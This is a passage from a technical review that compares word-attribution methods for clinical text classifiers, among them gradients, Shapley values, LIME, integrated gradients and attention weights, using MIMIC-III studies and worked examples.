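In this formula, the word's value z_i can affect the score only through R_h, as the values of all the other words do. The method therefore scores an absent word the same way as a word that the notes repeat twenty times, and it ranks the entire vocabulary for every patient. If "levophed" and "norepinephrine" have the same encoder weights, they get the same score even in a note that contains only one of them.

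The gradient correctly measures how the prediction would change if the note contained slightly more of a word, but the reader may want to know something else. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, illustrate the difference with a picture of a car. A gradient shows what would make the picture more or less like a car, but people usually want to know what makes it a car. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also considers plain gradients unsuitable for explaining individual effects. In its regression example, features with a linear effect got nearly the same score whatever their values were.

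The usual remedy is to multiply each word's gradient by its value in the note (gradient × value). In a linear model, this product is the word's contribution with a baseline of zero, so words can change rank just as they can between a list of weights and a list of contributions.

This table uses the TF-IDF values of the invented note about the patient on Levophed, with invented gradients:

| Word | Gradient | Value in the note | Gradient × value |
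|---|---|---|---|
| family | 0.08 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| levophed | 0.05 | 3.91 | 0.20 |
| norepinephrine | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

"Family" has the largest gradient, but "levophed" has the largest product, and "norepinephrine" drops out because the note doesn't mention it.

Multiplying the gradient by the input value also helps with differences in scale, which affect gradients as they do linear weights. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that gradients can mislead unless the inputs have similar scales, and the scale of TF-IDF values varies from word to word. If "levophed" and "pt" had equal gradients, they would rank equally on a list ordered by gradient, even though one more mention of "levophed" would change the output over 30 times as much as one more mention of "pt".

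Gradient × value can never show that the model used a word's absence. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that the method implicitly compares each input with zero, so the score approaches zero as the value does. If missing words may be informative, one can instead multiply the gradient by the value minus its average, as with the average baseline for linear models.

Neither version is reliable where the model's response levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, on the flat part, the gradient is zero, so gradient × value is also zero, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if five mentions of "levophed" have already raised the predicted risk as far as the word can, both methods may leave "levophed" off the list. Integrated gradients,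 which the paper proposes, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the note.

Gradients can also describe how the model would respond to notes that nobody would write. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models that give identical outputs on all realistic data, but one would also respond to a certain variable on unrealistic data. By the paper's standard, that variable should score zero in both models, but all four gradient-based methods tested gave it a nonzero score in the model that could respond to it. Clinical templates create the same situation. The template always prints "norepinephrine (Levophed)", but the gradient for one name still describes a note in which that name becomes more frequent and the other doesn't.

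### Comparing a patient with other patients

A later method, DeepSHAP, replaces gradients with differences between real patients. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, designed it for any chain of models in which each model's output is the next one's input. DeepSHAP runs the chain on the patient and on a comparison patient, then works backwards from the difference between the two outputs.

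Suppose an entry of R is 0.5 higher for the patient than for the comparison patient, and this entry contributes +0.2 to the difference in the classifier's output. Each unit of difference in the entry then contributes 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If "levophed" accounts for 0.1 of that 0.5 difference, it gets 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Adding these amounts over all entries gives the word's score for this pair of patients. The method repeats the calculation with many comparison patients and averages the results. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the patient and its average output for the comparison group.

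DeepSHAP also works if the second model is a tree ensemble. Gradients are useless there because a tree's output doesn't change until an input crosses a threshold.

The list depends on the comparison group. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of death within fifteen years for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex were among the main reasons for the prediction. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing patients with others of similar age and sex. For hospital notes, one might choose patients from the same ward, so that words that appear in every note from that ward don't fill the top of the list. They tested the method on gene data, health surveys, images and financial records, so their results don't show how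 well it works on clinical text.

### Ranking words by reconstruction error

Sushil and colleagues also tried to find out what the vector R contains before any classifier uses it. For each word, they measured the squared difference between its original value and the value the autoencoder rebuilt, averaged over the training patients. They treated a small average difference as a sign that R encodes the word well.

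Surprisingly, the reconstruction error rose with word frequency across the vocabulary, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). The best-reconstructed words included "stumnz", "jajhnx", "contbributing" and "pre-exiusting". The worst were "picc" (a type of catheter) and "woman", followed by words such as "man", "stent", "wife" and "bleed".

The 2017 paper suggests that frequent words have high entropy, meaning their values vary a lot and are hard to predict. The 2018 paper adds that the network may have memorised the rare words.

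Neither paper considers a simpler explanation, that a network can get a tiny error on a rare word by always outputting zero for it. Suppose a misspelling occurs once in the notes of 5 of the 24,650 training patients. By the basic TF-IDF formula, its value is log(24,650/5), or 8.5, for those five patients and zero for everyone else. Always outputting zero gives an average squared error of 8.5² × 5/24,650, or about 0.015. For a word that occurs once in the notes of half the patients, the value is 0.69, and always outputting zero gives an error of 0.24, about 16 times as large. The rare word would look much better encoded, even though the network had learned nothing about either word.

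This fits the entropy explanation fairly well, since a word that is almost always absent is easy to predict. It is harder to reconcile with memorisation, which would require the vector to contain information about the misspellings. The errors alone can't show which explanation is right, so this list does not show what the vector encodes.

The vector also seems to contain information about some of the worst-reconstructed words. A classifier that received only R predicted the patient's sex with an F-score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. It could hardly have done this if the vector had lost the information in "woman", "man", "he" and "wife", which are all among the ten worst.

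A fairer ranking would compare each word's error with the error of always guessing the word's average value. A misspelling that the network ignores would then score no better than the guess, however small its error. Another option is to train a small classifier to tell from R whether a given word was in the notes. If the classifier can't do better than chance for "contbributing", R doesn't usefully encode that word.

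### Medical concepts instead of words

The researchers repeated the work with medical concepts in place of words. A program called CLAMP found problems, treatments and tests in the notes and replaced each with its identifier in the UMLS, a large medical thesaurus in which different names for the same thing share an identifier. Each identifier was labeled as present or absent, so diagnosed pneumonia and ruled-out pneumonia were separate entries. This gave 83,310 entries, compared with 71,001 for words. The autoencoder for concepts used a vector of 300 numbers and blanked out 40% of the inputs during training.

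On paper, concepts fix several weaknesses of word lists, including scattered synonyms and lost negations. In the predictions, though, they brought no gain. When the classifiers received the words or concepts directly, without the autoencoder, concepts were significantly worse on three of the six tasks:

| Task | Measure | Words | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | AUC | 0.946 | 0.909 |
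| Death within a year of discharge | AUC | 0.794 | 0.699 |
| Sex | F-score | 0.985 | 0.750 |

There was no significant difference for death within 30 days of discharge, the main diagnosis category or the main procedure category.

Sushil and colleagues give two main reasons. Keeping only problems, treatments and tests removes other useful words, such as "expired", which indicates death, and pronouns, which indicate sex. The program also makes mistakes when it identifies concepts, and those mistakes carry over to the classifier.

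With the learned vectors, they report no significant difference between words and concepts on any task. That is surprising for sex prediction, where the F-scores were 0.88 with words and 0.62 with concepts on a test set of about 3,000 patients. For predicting death within 30 days or a year, the scores for the two kinds of vector were within about 0.01 of each other.

They conclude that the resource-intensive step of identifying concepts isn't necessary. That conclusion is reasonable for prediction, but a developer who needs a list might accept a small loss of accuracy to see "pneumonia, absent" as a single entry. The study can't show whether doctors would find such lists easier to use, because all of its published per-patient lists consist of words.

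## Ranking words in neural models that read text in order

In a bag-of-words model, every mention of "pneumonia" has the same effect on the score. Neural models that read text in order can respond differently to "no pneumonia" and "treated for pneumonia", so an attribution method may have to give the same word different scores in different sentences. The two main kinds of these models are recurrent networks, which read the text word by word and update a running summary, and transformers, which process all the words together and adjust each word's representation based on the words around it. Both start by turning each word into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training.

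Many of these models calculate attention weights, but researchers disagree about whether these weights can be used to rank words. The other methods either alter the text and measure how the output changes, or calculate gradients.

### Deleting one word at a time

The most direct method is to delete a word, rerun the model and record how far the predicted probability falls. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this to neural text models, erasing words, phrases, single embedding entries and units inside the network. The paper also proposed looking for words whose removal improves a prediction, since the model may be relying on them wrongly.

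For a global list, one can average the effect over many texts. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a review, gives the formula as

I(d) = (1/|E|) × sum over all texts e of [S(e, c) − S(e, c, ¬d)] ÷ S(e, c).

E is the collection of texts, S(e, c) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label c, and ¬d means d has been erased. A helpful word therefore gets a negative score. Dividing by S(e, c) gives confident predictions a lot of weight. If erasing a word lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.98, that text adds −1.0 to the sum, whereas a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 adds only −0.3. Averaging the change in log-odds would weight the texts more evenly.

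Deleting single words fails when the text is redundant. Suppose a model outputs 1 (death) if either "expired" or "deceased" is present and 0 otherwise, and a note contains both. Deleting either word leaves the other, so the output stays at 1 and both words score 0. The list would show no reason for the prediction, although the model used only these two words. This is a practical problem in hospital notes because staff copy text, and a phrase pasted into five daily notes is still there after one deletion.

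The opposite happens if the model outputs 1 only when both words are present. Deleting either word lowers the output to 0, so each scores 1 and the two scores add up to 2, twice the model's output.

Deleting words also produces unnatural text. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) warns that altered text can be incoherent and still get a confident prediction. A change in the output may reflect the broken sentence as much as the missing word.

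### Shapley values

Shapley values solve the problem of redundant words by measuring each word's effect in many contexts. One starts with an empty note, adds the words one at a time and records how much each changes the output. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

In the example, whichever word comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so "expired" and "deceased" get 0.5 each. The general formula for a note with M words is

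φ_i = sum over all sets S without word i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. With two words, the sets without "expired" are the empty set and the set containing only "deceased". Both have a weight of ½, so the score is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline value, absent words get zero, and a word's score can't fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context.

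Shapley values can't show whether two words are duplicates or depend on each other, because both words get 0.5 in either case. Leave-one-out scores can, because both words score 0 if they are duplicates and 1 if the model needs both. Deleting the top few words of a Shapley list one at a time is therefore a useful additional check.

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so all practical versions are approximations. They also need something to put in place of a missing word. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a subset as the average prediction given the words that remain. This average is hard to calculate, so a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, although neighbouring words in a sentence clearly aren't.

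### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one note. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the note, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ is a setting.
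4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word, using at most K words.

The weights of the linear model are the attribution scores. In the original version, each distinct word is either present or absent throughout the text, so all mentions of "fever" share one score. Sharing a score helps with copied phrases, but "fever" then gets the same score in "no fever" and "high fever". *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* describes a version that masks individual tokens, uses 5,000 to 10,000 masked copies of each text, and keeps the top 5 or 10 tokens.

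The LIME scores for "expired" and "deceased" depend on σ, which sets the weight of each copy. The four possible copies keep both words, only "expired", only "deceased", or neither. If all four count equally, the linear model gives each word 0.5. With weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each copy with one word and 0.1 for the empty one, each word gets 0.2. As the weight of the empty copy approaches zero, so do the scores, because the prediction changes only in that copy. A published LIME list should therefore include σ.

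*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* points out that repeated runs can also give different lists because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but warned that no sparse linear model will be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the note. They suggested showing the user a measure of how well the linear model fits the sampled copies.

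Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, uses the same kind of regression with different weights, chosen so that the result approximates Shapley values. A copy that keeps s of the M words gets the weight

(M − 1) ÷ [(number of ways to choose s words from M) × s × (M − s)].

For a four-word text, the weight is 0.25 for a copy with one or three words and 0.125 for a copy with two. Nearly empty copies therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty ones little weight. The linear model must also match the classifier exactly on the full and the empty text. In the example, this fixes the scores at 0.5 and 0.5, and there is no σ to choose.

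### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids deleting words. For text, the path along which it averages the gradient moves all the embeddings together from the baseline to their actual values. The formula in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the way from x′ to x. In a text model, x_i is one entry of a word's embedding, so the word's score is the sum of the scores of all its entries. Software approximates the integral with an average over steps, and the paper found 20 to 300 steps to be enough in most cases.

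Integrated gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output for the note minus its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. If a note has a predicted risk of 0.70 and the baseline 0.10, the scores should total 0.60. If they don't, the calculation needs more steps. A correct total doesn't show that the method has divided it sensibly. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because raising the other would change nothing. Shapley values give each input half. Both methods produce the correct total, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls the choice between them somewhat subjective.

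The original paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and they prove four results to replace them. These proofs are useful only if the user cares about the properties they assume.

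The usual baseline for text is an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. According to the original paper, it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Another option is a text made entirely of padding, the filler token used to bring short texts to a fixed length. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, used this baseline for a classifier that judges whether published medical studies are methodologically rigorous. The classifier gave the padding text an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, while 41.5% of the studies in their sample were. The word scores therefore explain a rise in probability from 11.7%, and the researchers warn that this may inflate the scores of words that favour a positive verdict. Running the classifier on the baseline takes a second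 and shows whether a word list has this problem.

In a recurrent or transformer model, the plain gradients for a word's embedding entries must also be combined into one score per word. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) tested three ways of doing this on artificial notes for which they knew the right answer. They assembled the notes from MIMIC-III sentences and labelled a note septic if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. For one recurrent network, multiplying each gradient by the embedding entry and summing the results put 50.2% of the right words at the top, compared with 38.2% for summing the squared gradients and 33.5% for summing the plain gradients. Multiplying by the embedding worked best for all four networks tested. Even so, about half of the top words were wrong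 by this measure, partly because the answer key included negation words that a model did not necessarily need.

### What each method costs

The methods differ greatly in how often they run the model. For a text of 512 tokens, the usual limit for older transformers, the numbers are roughly these:

| Method | Runs of the model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 512 | Redundant words score zero |
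| LIME | 5,000 or more | Scores vary with σ and between runs |
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁵¹² | Impossible to calculate |
| SHAP with grouped words | 86 | Scores depend on the grouping |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300, each with a gradient | Scores depend on the baseline |

The figure of 86 comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used SHAP's partition explainer. It groups neighbouring tokens in a tree and masks whole groups at once. This produces Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who act in groups.

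Integrated gradients needs no more model runs for a long text than for a short one, although each run takes longer. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) chose it over SHAP and deletion for this reason, since a patient's record can span years. However, integrated gradients needs access to the model's gradients, so it can't explain a commercial model that returns only a prediction. The perturbation methods can, if the prediction includes a probability.

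The choice of method also affects the list. In Zhou and colleagues' study, SHAP and integrated gradients scores had a correlation of only 0.37, although the two methods did about equally well when the researchers masked the top-ranked tokens and measured the effect on the prediction. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods on medical abstracts. The lists overlapped most for well-defined disease categories and much less when the model was uncertain. Disagreement between two methods may therefore be a sign of an uncertain prediction, though the study used abstracts rather than patient notes.

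### One word, two contexts

*Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes* (Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai, 2019) used integrated gradients to compare a model that reads text in order with one that doesn't. The researchers pretrained a recurrent network to predict the next word in MIMIC-III notes, then used it to read each note word by word. A second network combined the notes with the rest of the record. One task was to identify the main diagnosis category at discharge.

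The researchers published scores for excerpts from a few discharge summaries. Each summary stated the diagnosis after the phrase "discharge diagnoses" and mentioned it again in a less relevant place, such as a note of "no family history" of diabetes. The recurrent model responded only to the mention after "discharge diagnoses". The bag-of-words model couldn't distinguish the mentions and responded to key words throughout the text.

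This shows what word order can add to a list, but the evidence is a handful of examples. To make the scores easier to read, the researchers ran a version of the model that used only the one note, so the scores don't explain the prediction made from the full record.

The benefit also depended on the task. With the full record, the recurrent model's first choice of diagnosis category was right for 67.1% of stays, compared with 59.2% for the best bag-of-words model. For predicting death in hospital, the AUCs were almost identical, at 0.882 and 0.880. Identifying the diagnosis depends on finding the sentence that states it, while predicting death may draw on words scattered across the notes, whose order matters less.

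### Word pieces and phrases

Transformers split rare words into pieces, and the attribution method scores each piece. Suppose "levophed" becomes "lev", "oph" and "ed", with scores of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, and "fever" stays whole and scores 0.15. A list of pieces would put "fever" first. Adding the piece scores gives "levophed" 0.24 and puts it first, while averaging them gives it 0.08 and leaves it below "fever". Adding is the natural choice for Shapley values and integrated gradients because it keeps the total unchanged. Leave-one-out should delete all of a word's pieces together. Zhou and colleagues scored the pieces separately and warn that such scores may not match units a person would recognise, especially for numbers.

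Single words can also be too small a unit, since "speech" and "delay" mean more together. In *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*, Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026) took phrases directly from the tree that SHAP's partition explainer builds. Their transformer recognised speech and language delay in notes from routine check-ups of young children with an AUC of 0.98. Each group of neighbouring tokens in the tree has its own Owen value, and the researchers ranked the groups by their average value. "Expressive speech delay", "speech delay" and "expressive speech" ranked highest.

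This is much easier to read than a list of pieces, but the three phrases overlap, so they aren't three separate reasons. The model also split long notes into chunks of up to 512 tokens and used only the highest chunk score as the score for the visit. A phrase could be removed from any other chunk without changing the prediction, even if it described the delay just as clearly.

### Rules made of phrases

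A ranked list doesn't show how words combine. To address this, Sushil and colleagues (2020) turned a recurrent network's behaviour into if-then rules. They used skip-grams, which are sequences of one to four words that may skip up to two words, so that "no infection" also matches "no sign of infection".

They scored each skip-gram by the average score of its words and kept the 50 highest-scoring in each note, ignoring sign, and the top 5,000 overall. They reduced the scores to five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, with zero for absent skip-grams. They then trained a standard rule-learning program on these levels to reproduce the network's predictions.

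For a network that detected sepsis from discharge notes, one rule predicted sepsis when the phrase "sepsis major surgical" had a strongly positive score. It was correct for all 209 training notes it covered. The full set of 16 rules matched the network's predictions on new notes with an F-score of 97.9%. A set of 825 rules learned only from the presence of phrases, without the network's scores, reached 61.7%. The task was harder with notes other than discharge notes, and the F-score for rules that used the network's scores fell to 77.3% with 196 rules.

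The comparison with presence alone is somewhat unfair, because the scores come from the network's gradients for the class it predicted and may carry information about the prediction that the text doesn't. Applying the rules to a new note also requires running the network first, so the rules summarise what the network responds to but can't replace it as a simpler classifier.

Phrases made the rules easier to read but not more accurate. On the artificial sepsis notes, single-word rules matched the networks about as well as phrase rules did, but one single-word rule included "no" without showing what it negated.

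### Text blocks in very long notes

In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) developed the Masked Sampling Procedure for a transformer that accepts up to 32,768 tokens. The procedure ranks blocks of 10 tokens instead of words. Each run masks each block with a probability of 0.1 and records how far the predicted probability falls. A block's score is the average fall in the runs that masked it minus the average fall in the runs that didn't.

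A thousand runs mask each block about 100 times, however long the note is, because every run masks many blocks at once. Testing pairs of blocks takes about 10,000 runs. Stremmel and colleagues compared the procedure with Sampling and Occlusion, an earlier method that masks one block at a time and repeatedly replaces the surrounding words with others suggested by a language model. On MIMIC-III discharge summaries, the earlier method took an average of 17.8 hours per note. Theirs took 0.89 hours, making it 20 times faster, at the setting they used when two clinicians rated the blocks blind. The paper's figure of "up to 100×" faster comes from masking half of the blocks in each run, which took 0.18 hours.

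The masking probability affects the scores as well as the speed. Suppose "expired" and "deceased" are in different blocks and either word alone is enough to produce the same output. With a probability of 0.1, masking "expired" changes the output only in the 10% of runs that also mask "deceased", so each block scores 0.1. With a probability of 0.5, each scores 0.5. A low probability therefore underrates words that have a synonym elsewhere in the note, as leave-one-out does, but a probability of 0.5 means testing the model on notes with about half their text missing.

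For a type of heart attack called subendocardial infarction, one of the top blocks was "lovenox bridge nstemi o n admission the patient had elevated". Masking it lowered the predicted probability by 0.42. A clinician can see at once that the block contains "NSTEMI", another name for the same diagnosis. But the block's boundaries are arbitrary, and the score doesn't show which of its words mattered.

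The procedure also gives each top block a p-value, using a bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the data. The null hypothesis is that the block is no more important to the prediction than randomly chosen blocks. All five examples in the paper had p-values below 0.001. These values call for some caution, because the highest-scoring of 160 blocks will usually beat a random one even if all the scores are noise. A stricter test would choose the blocks with one set of masked runs and calculate the p-values with another. In both cases, the p-value concerns only the model's response to the block.

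### Scores from a large language model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a large language model could do the attribution itself for BioLinkBERT, the transformer that judged whether a study was rigorous. They used records of 200 published studies of treatment, prevention and quality of care, so the results may not carry over to patient notes.

GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, could mask any tokens and receive BioLinkBERT's new prediction. It first masked each token on its own, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, and finally gave every token an importance score. In one version, GPT-4o received only the tokens' positions, and in another it also received the tokens themselves and the criteria for a rigorous study.

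To compare the methods, the researchers masked the top-ranked tokens step by step and averaged the change in the predicted probability in the expected direction. Higher is better:

| Method | Average change |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o with the tokens | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o with positions only | 0.025 |

GPT-4o's scores barely correlated with those from SHAP or integrated gradients. Both versions counted "pilot" in favour of rigour, contrary to the other two methods and to the human criteria. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per text.

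GPT-4o could query the classifier it was meant to explain, but its scores barely reflected what the classifier used. It had already seen the effect of masking each token, so a program that sorted those results would have produced a proper leave-one-out list. The weak step was turning the measurements into scores, which ordinary code does without error. A newer model might do better, but the study tested only GPT-4o. When a language model is asked which words in a note suggest death, without access to the classifier, its answer explains only the text.

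### Features inside a language model

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for medical concepts inside 11 open language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They gave the models MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. For each of 17 broad disease groups, they looked for the features that best separated that group's notes from the rest. In the Qwen models, the best single feature separated them with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92.

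They then tested whether these features simply detect disease names. All of the top ten features for a disease group were active on that group's full notes. In the Qwen models, only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and 0.3 to 0.6 were active on full notes from a neighbouring disease group. The researchers conclude that the features respond to the whole clinical narrative.

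The result rules out a plain search for the disease name. But a full note also contains the names of drugs, tests and procedures typical of the disease, and a feature could respond to many such words without using the narrative that connects them. Running the same test on notes with the words in random order would help show whether the feature uses the narrative or only the individual words.

The researchers also checked whether the models use the features. They strengthened the pattern for the correct disease group while a model chose among the 17 groups, and the probability of the right answer rose by 0.04 to 0.08 in the Qwen models. Random patterns of the same strength raised it much less. The effect was smaller in the Gemma models, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero.

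The recorded activity is evidence about the language model as well as the text, but it explains only that model, not a separate classifier that predicts death from the same notes. It also doesn't produce a word list. Sorting words by how active a feature is at each one would show where the feature responds, but an earlier word may have caused the response. To find the words responsible, researchers could apply integrated gradients to the feature's activity instead of the classifier's output.

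## Using attention weights as a ranking

The methods described so far calculate attribution scores after the model has made its prediction. A model with attention gives every position in the text a non-negative weight while making the prediction, and the weights add up to 1. These weights look like attribution scores, and sorting by them takes no extra runs of the model. According to *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), most work on explaining ICD coding models has relied on these weights.

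### How CAML assigns billing codes

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, introduced CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), which assigns ICD codes to discharge summaries. CAML turns each word into an embedding, then slides a window along the text and computes one vector per position. This step is the convolution:

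h_n = g(W ∗ [x_n, …, x_(n+k−1)] + b)

Here x_n is the embedding of word n, k is the number of words in the window, W and b are learned, and g is a non-linear function. The best window width was ten words.

The passage that justifies a diabetes code is rarely the one that justifies a code for a fracture, so each code ℓ has its own learned vector u_ℓ. Multiplying u_ℓ by h_n gives a relevance score for each position, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

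α_ℓ,n = exp(u_ℓ · h_n) ÷ sum over all positions m of exp(u_ℓ · h_m)

The weights determine how much each position adds to a single vector for the code:

v_ℓ = α_ℓ,1 × h_1 + α_ℓ,2 × h_2 + …

A logistic regression on v_ℓ then gives the probability of the code, σ(β_ℓ · v_ℓ + b_ℓ).

To explain a code, the researchers extracted the four words at the position with the highest attention weight, along with five words of context on each side, for a physician to rate. For "aneurysm of other visceral artery", the four words were "hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm". A bag-of-words logistic regression, which scored each four-word stretch by adding up the weights of its words, picked the same passage.

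Attention weights must add up to 1, so when a note repeats text, each copy gets less weight. Suppose three positions have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the text at the first position appears twice, each copy gets 0.40, but together they get 0.80. A list made from attention should therefore add up the weights of repeated phrases.

### Why a position's weight is not a word's weight

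An attention weight has no sign, and it is only one of two factors in a position's effect on the score. Substituting the formula for v_ℓ into the logistic regression gives

score = b_ℓ + sum over all positions n of α_ℓ,n × (β_ℓ · h_n).

This has the same form as the sum for a linear bag-of-words model. Take an invented note and a code for pneumonia:

| Text at the position | Attention | β · h | Contribution to the score |
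|---|---|---|---|
| no evidence of pneumonia | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| ceftriaxone for new infiltrate | 0.3 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| all other text | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by attention puts "no evidence of pneumonia" first, although it lowered the score. The antibiotic and the X-ray finding are what raised it.

Even the contributions apply to positions rather than individual words, because h_n already includes information from the neighbouring words. CAML gives each weight to a window of ten words but highlights only four in the explanation, so the weight may be due to the other six. In a recurrent network, the vector at "fever" can contain information from anywhere in the note, so a high weight there means that the model used that vector, which may mostly reflect other words.

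Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured how much this mixing matters, using reviews and questions sorted by topic. They set the attention weights to zero one at a time, highest first, rescaling the rest each time, until the model's decision changed. Recurrent models often needed a large share of the weights removed. Models that mixed in only the two nearest words on each side needed far fewer removals, and models with no mixing needed fewer still. The recurrent network had apparently spread the signal from a few informative words over many positions.

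They also compared attention with a ranking by gradient. In every model that mixed in neighbouring words, the gradient ranking was faster to change the decision in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### Attention tested on hospital notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, tested attention on two collections of hospital records. They used MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had. The other collection covered 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacement surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital, and they used it to predict readmission for complications within 30 days, separately for hip and knee surgery.

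Each task had three versions of the model, each with a different encoder, the part that produces the vectors h_n. One encoder was an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, that processed the text in both directions, and another was a convolution. The third, a projection encoder, transformed each word's embedding independently of the surrounding words.

The researchers ranked the words of each note by attention and by gradient and compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation. This is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average correlations were 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM and 0.55 to 0.89 for the projection encoder. Ignoring ties, the rankings put 62% to 75% of pairs in the same order for the LSTM and 78% to 95% for the projection encoder, compared with 50% expected by chance. The two models differed most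 on the 25 acute conditions, where the average correlation was 0.24 for the LSTM and 0.89 for the projection encoder.

Gradients are an imperfect standard, so a low correlation doesn't show which ranking is wrong. But the comparison was the same for both encoders, and agreement was much better when each vector came from a single word, which suggests that mixing is the main problem. The LSTM's correlations were statistically significant in every note, but in a text of thousands of words even a weak correlation is significant.

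The researchers then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one test, they shuffled each note's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In another, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but barely change the output. With all three encoders, most predictions stayed the same. For one MIMIC-III note, very different weights moved the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

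Finally, they replaced the attention weights with weights from a bag-of-words logistic regression. They took the absolute value of each word's log odds, the weight it has in the regression, and passed these values through a softmax. A word's relevance score was therefore the same wherever it appeared. The table shows the AUCs:

| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM, no attention | LSTM with attention | Log odds swapped in at test time | Log odds used in training too |
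|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Acute conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Replacing the learned attention weights with log odds at test time lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.03 on three tasks and raised it for knee surgery. The drop was larger for the acute conditions, where the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.81, so the learned weights mattered there. When the LSTM was trained with the log odds from the start, it did about as well as with learned attention on every task. The two sets of weights often differed considerably, so they could highlight different words even when accuracy was similar.

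Jain and colleagues conclude that treating attention weights as explanations of these predictions is unwarranted.

### Do other weights with the same output refute the explanation?

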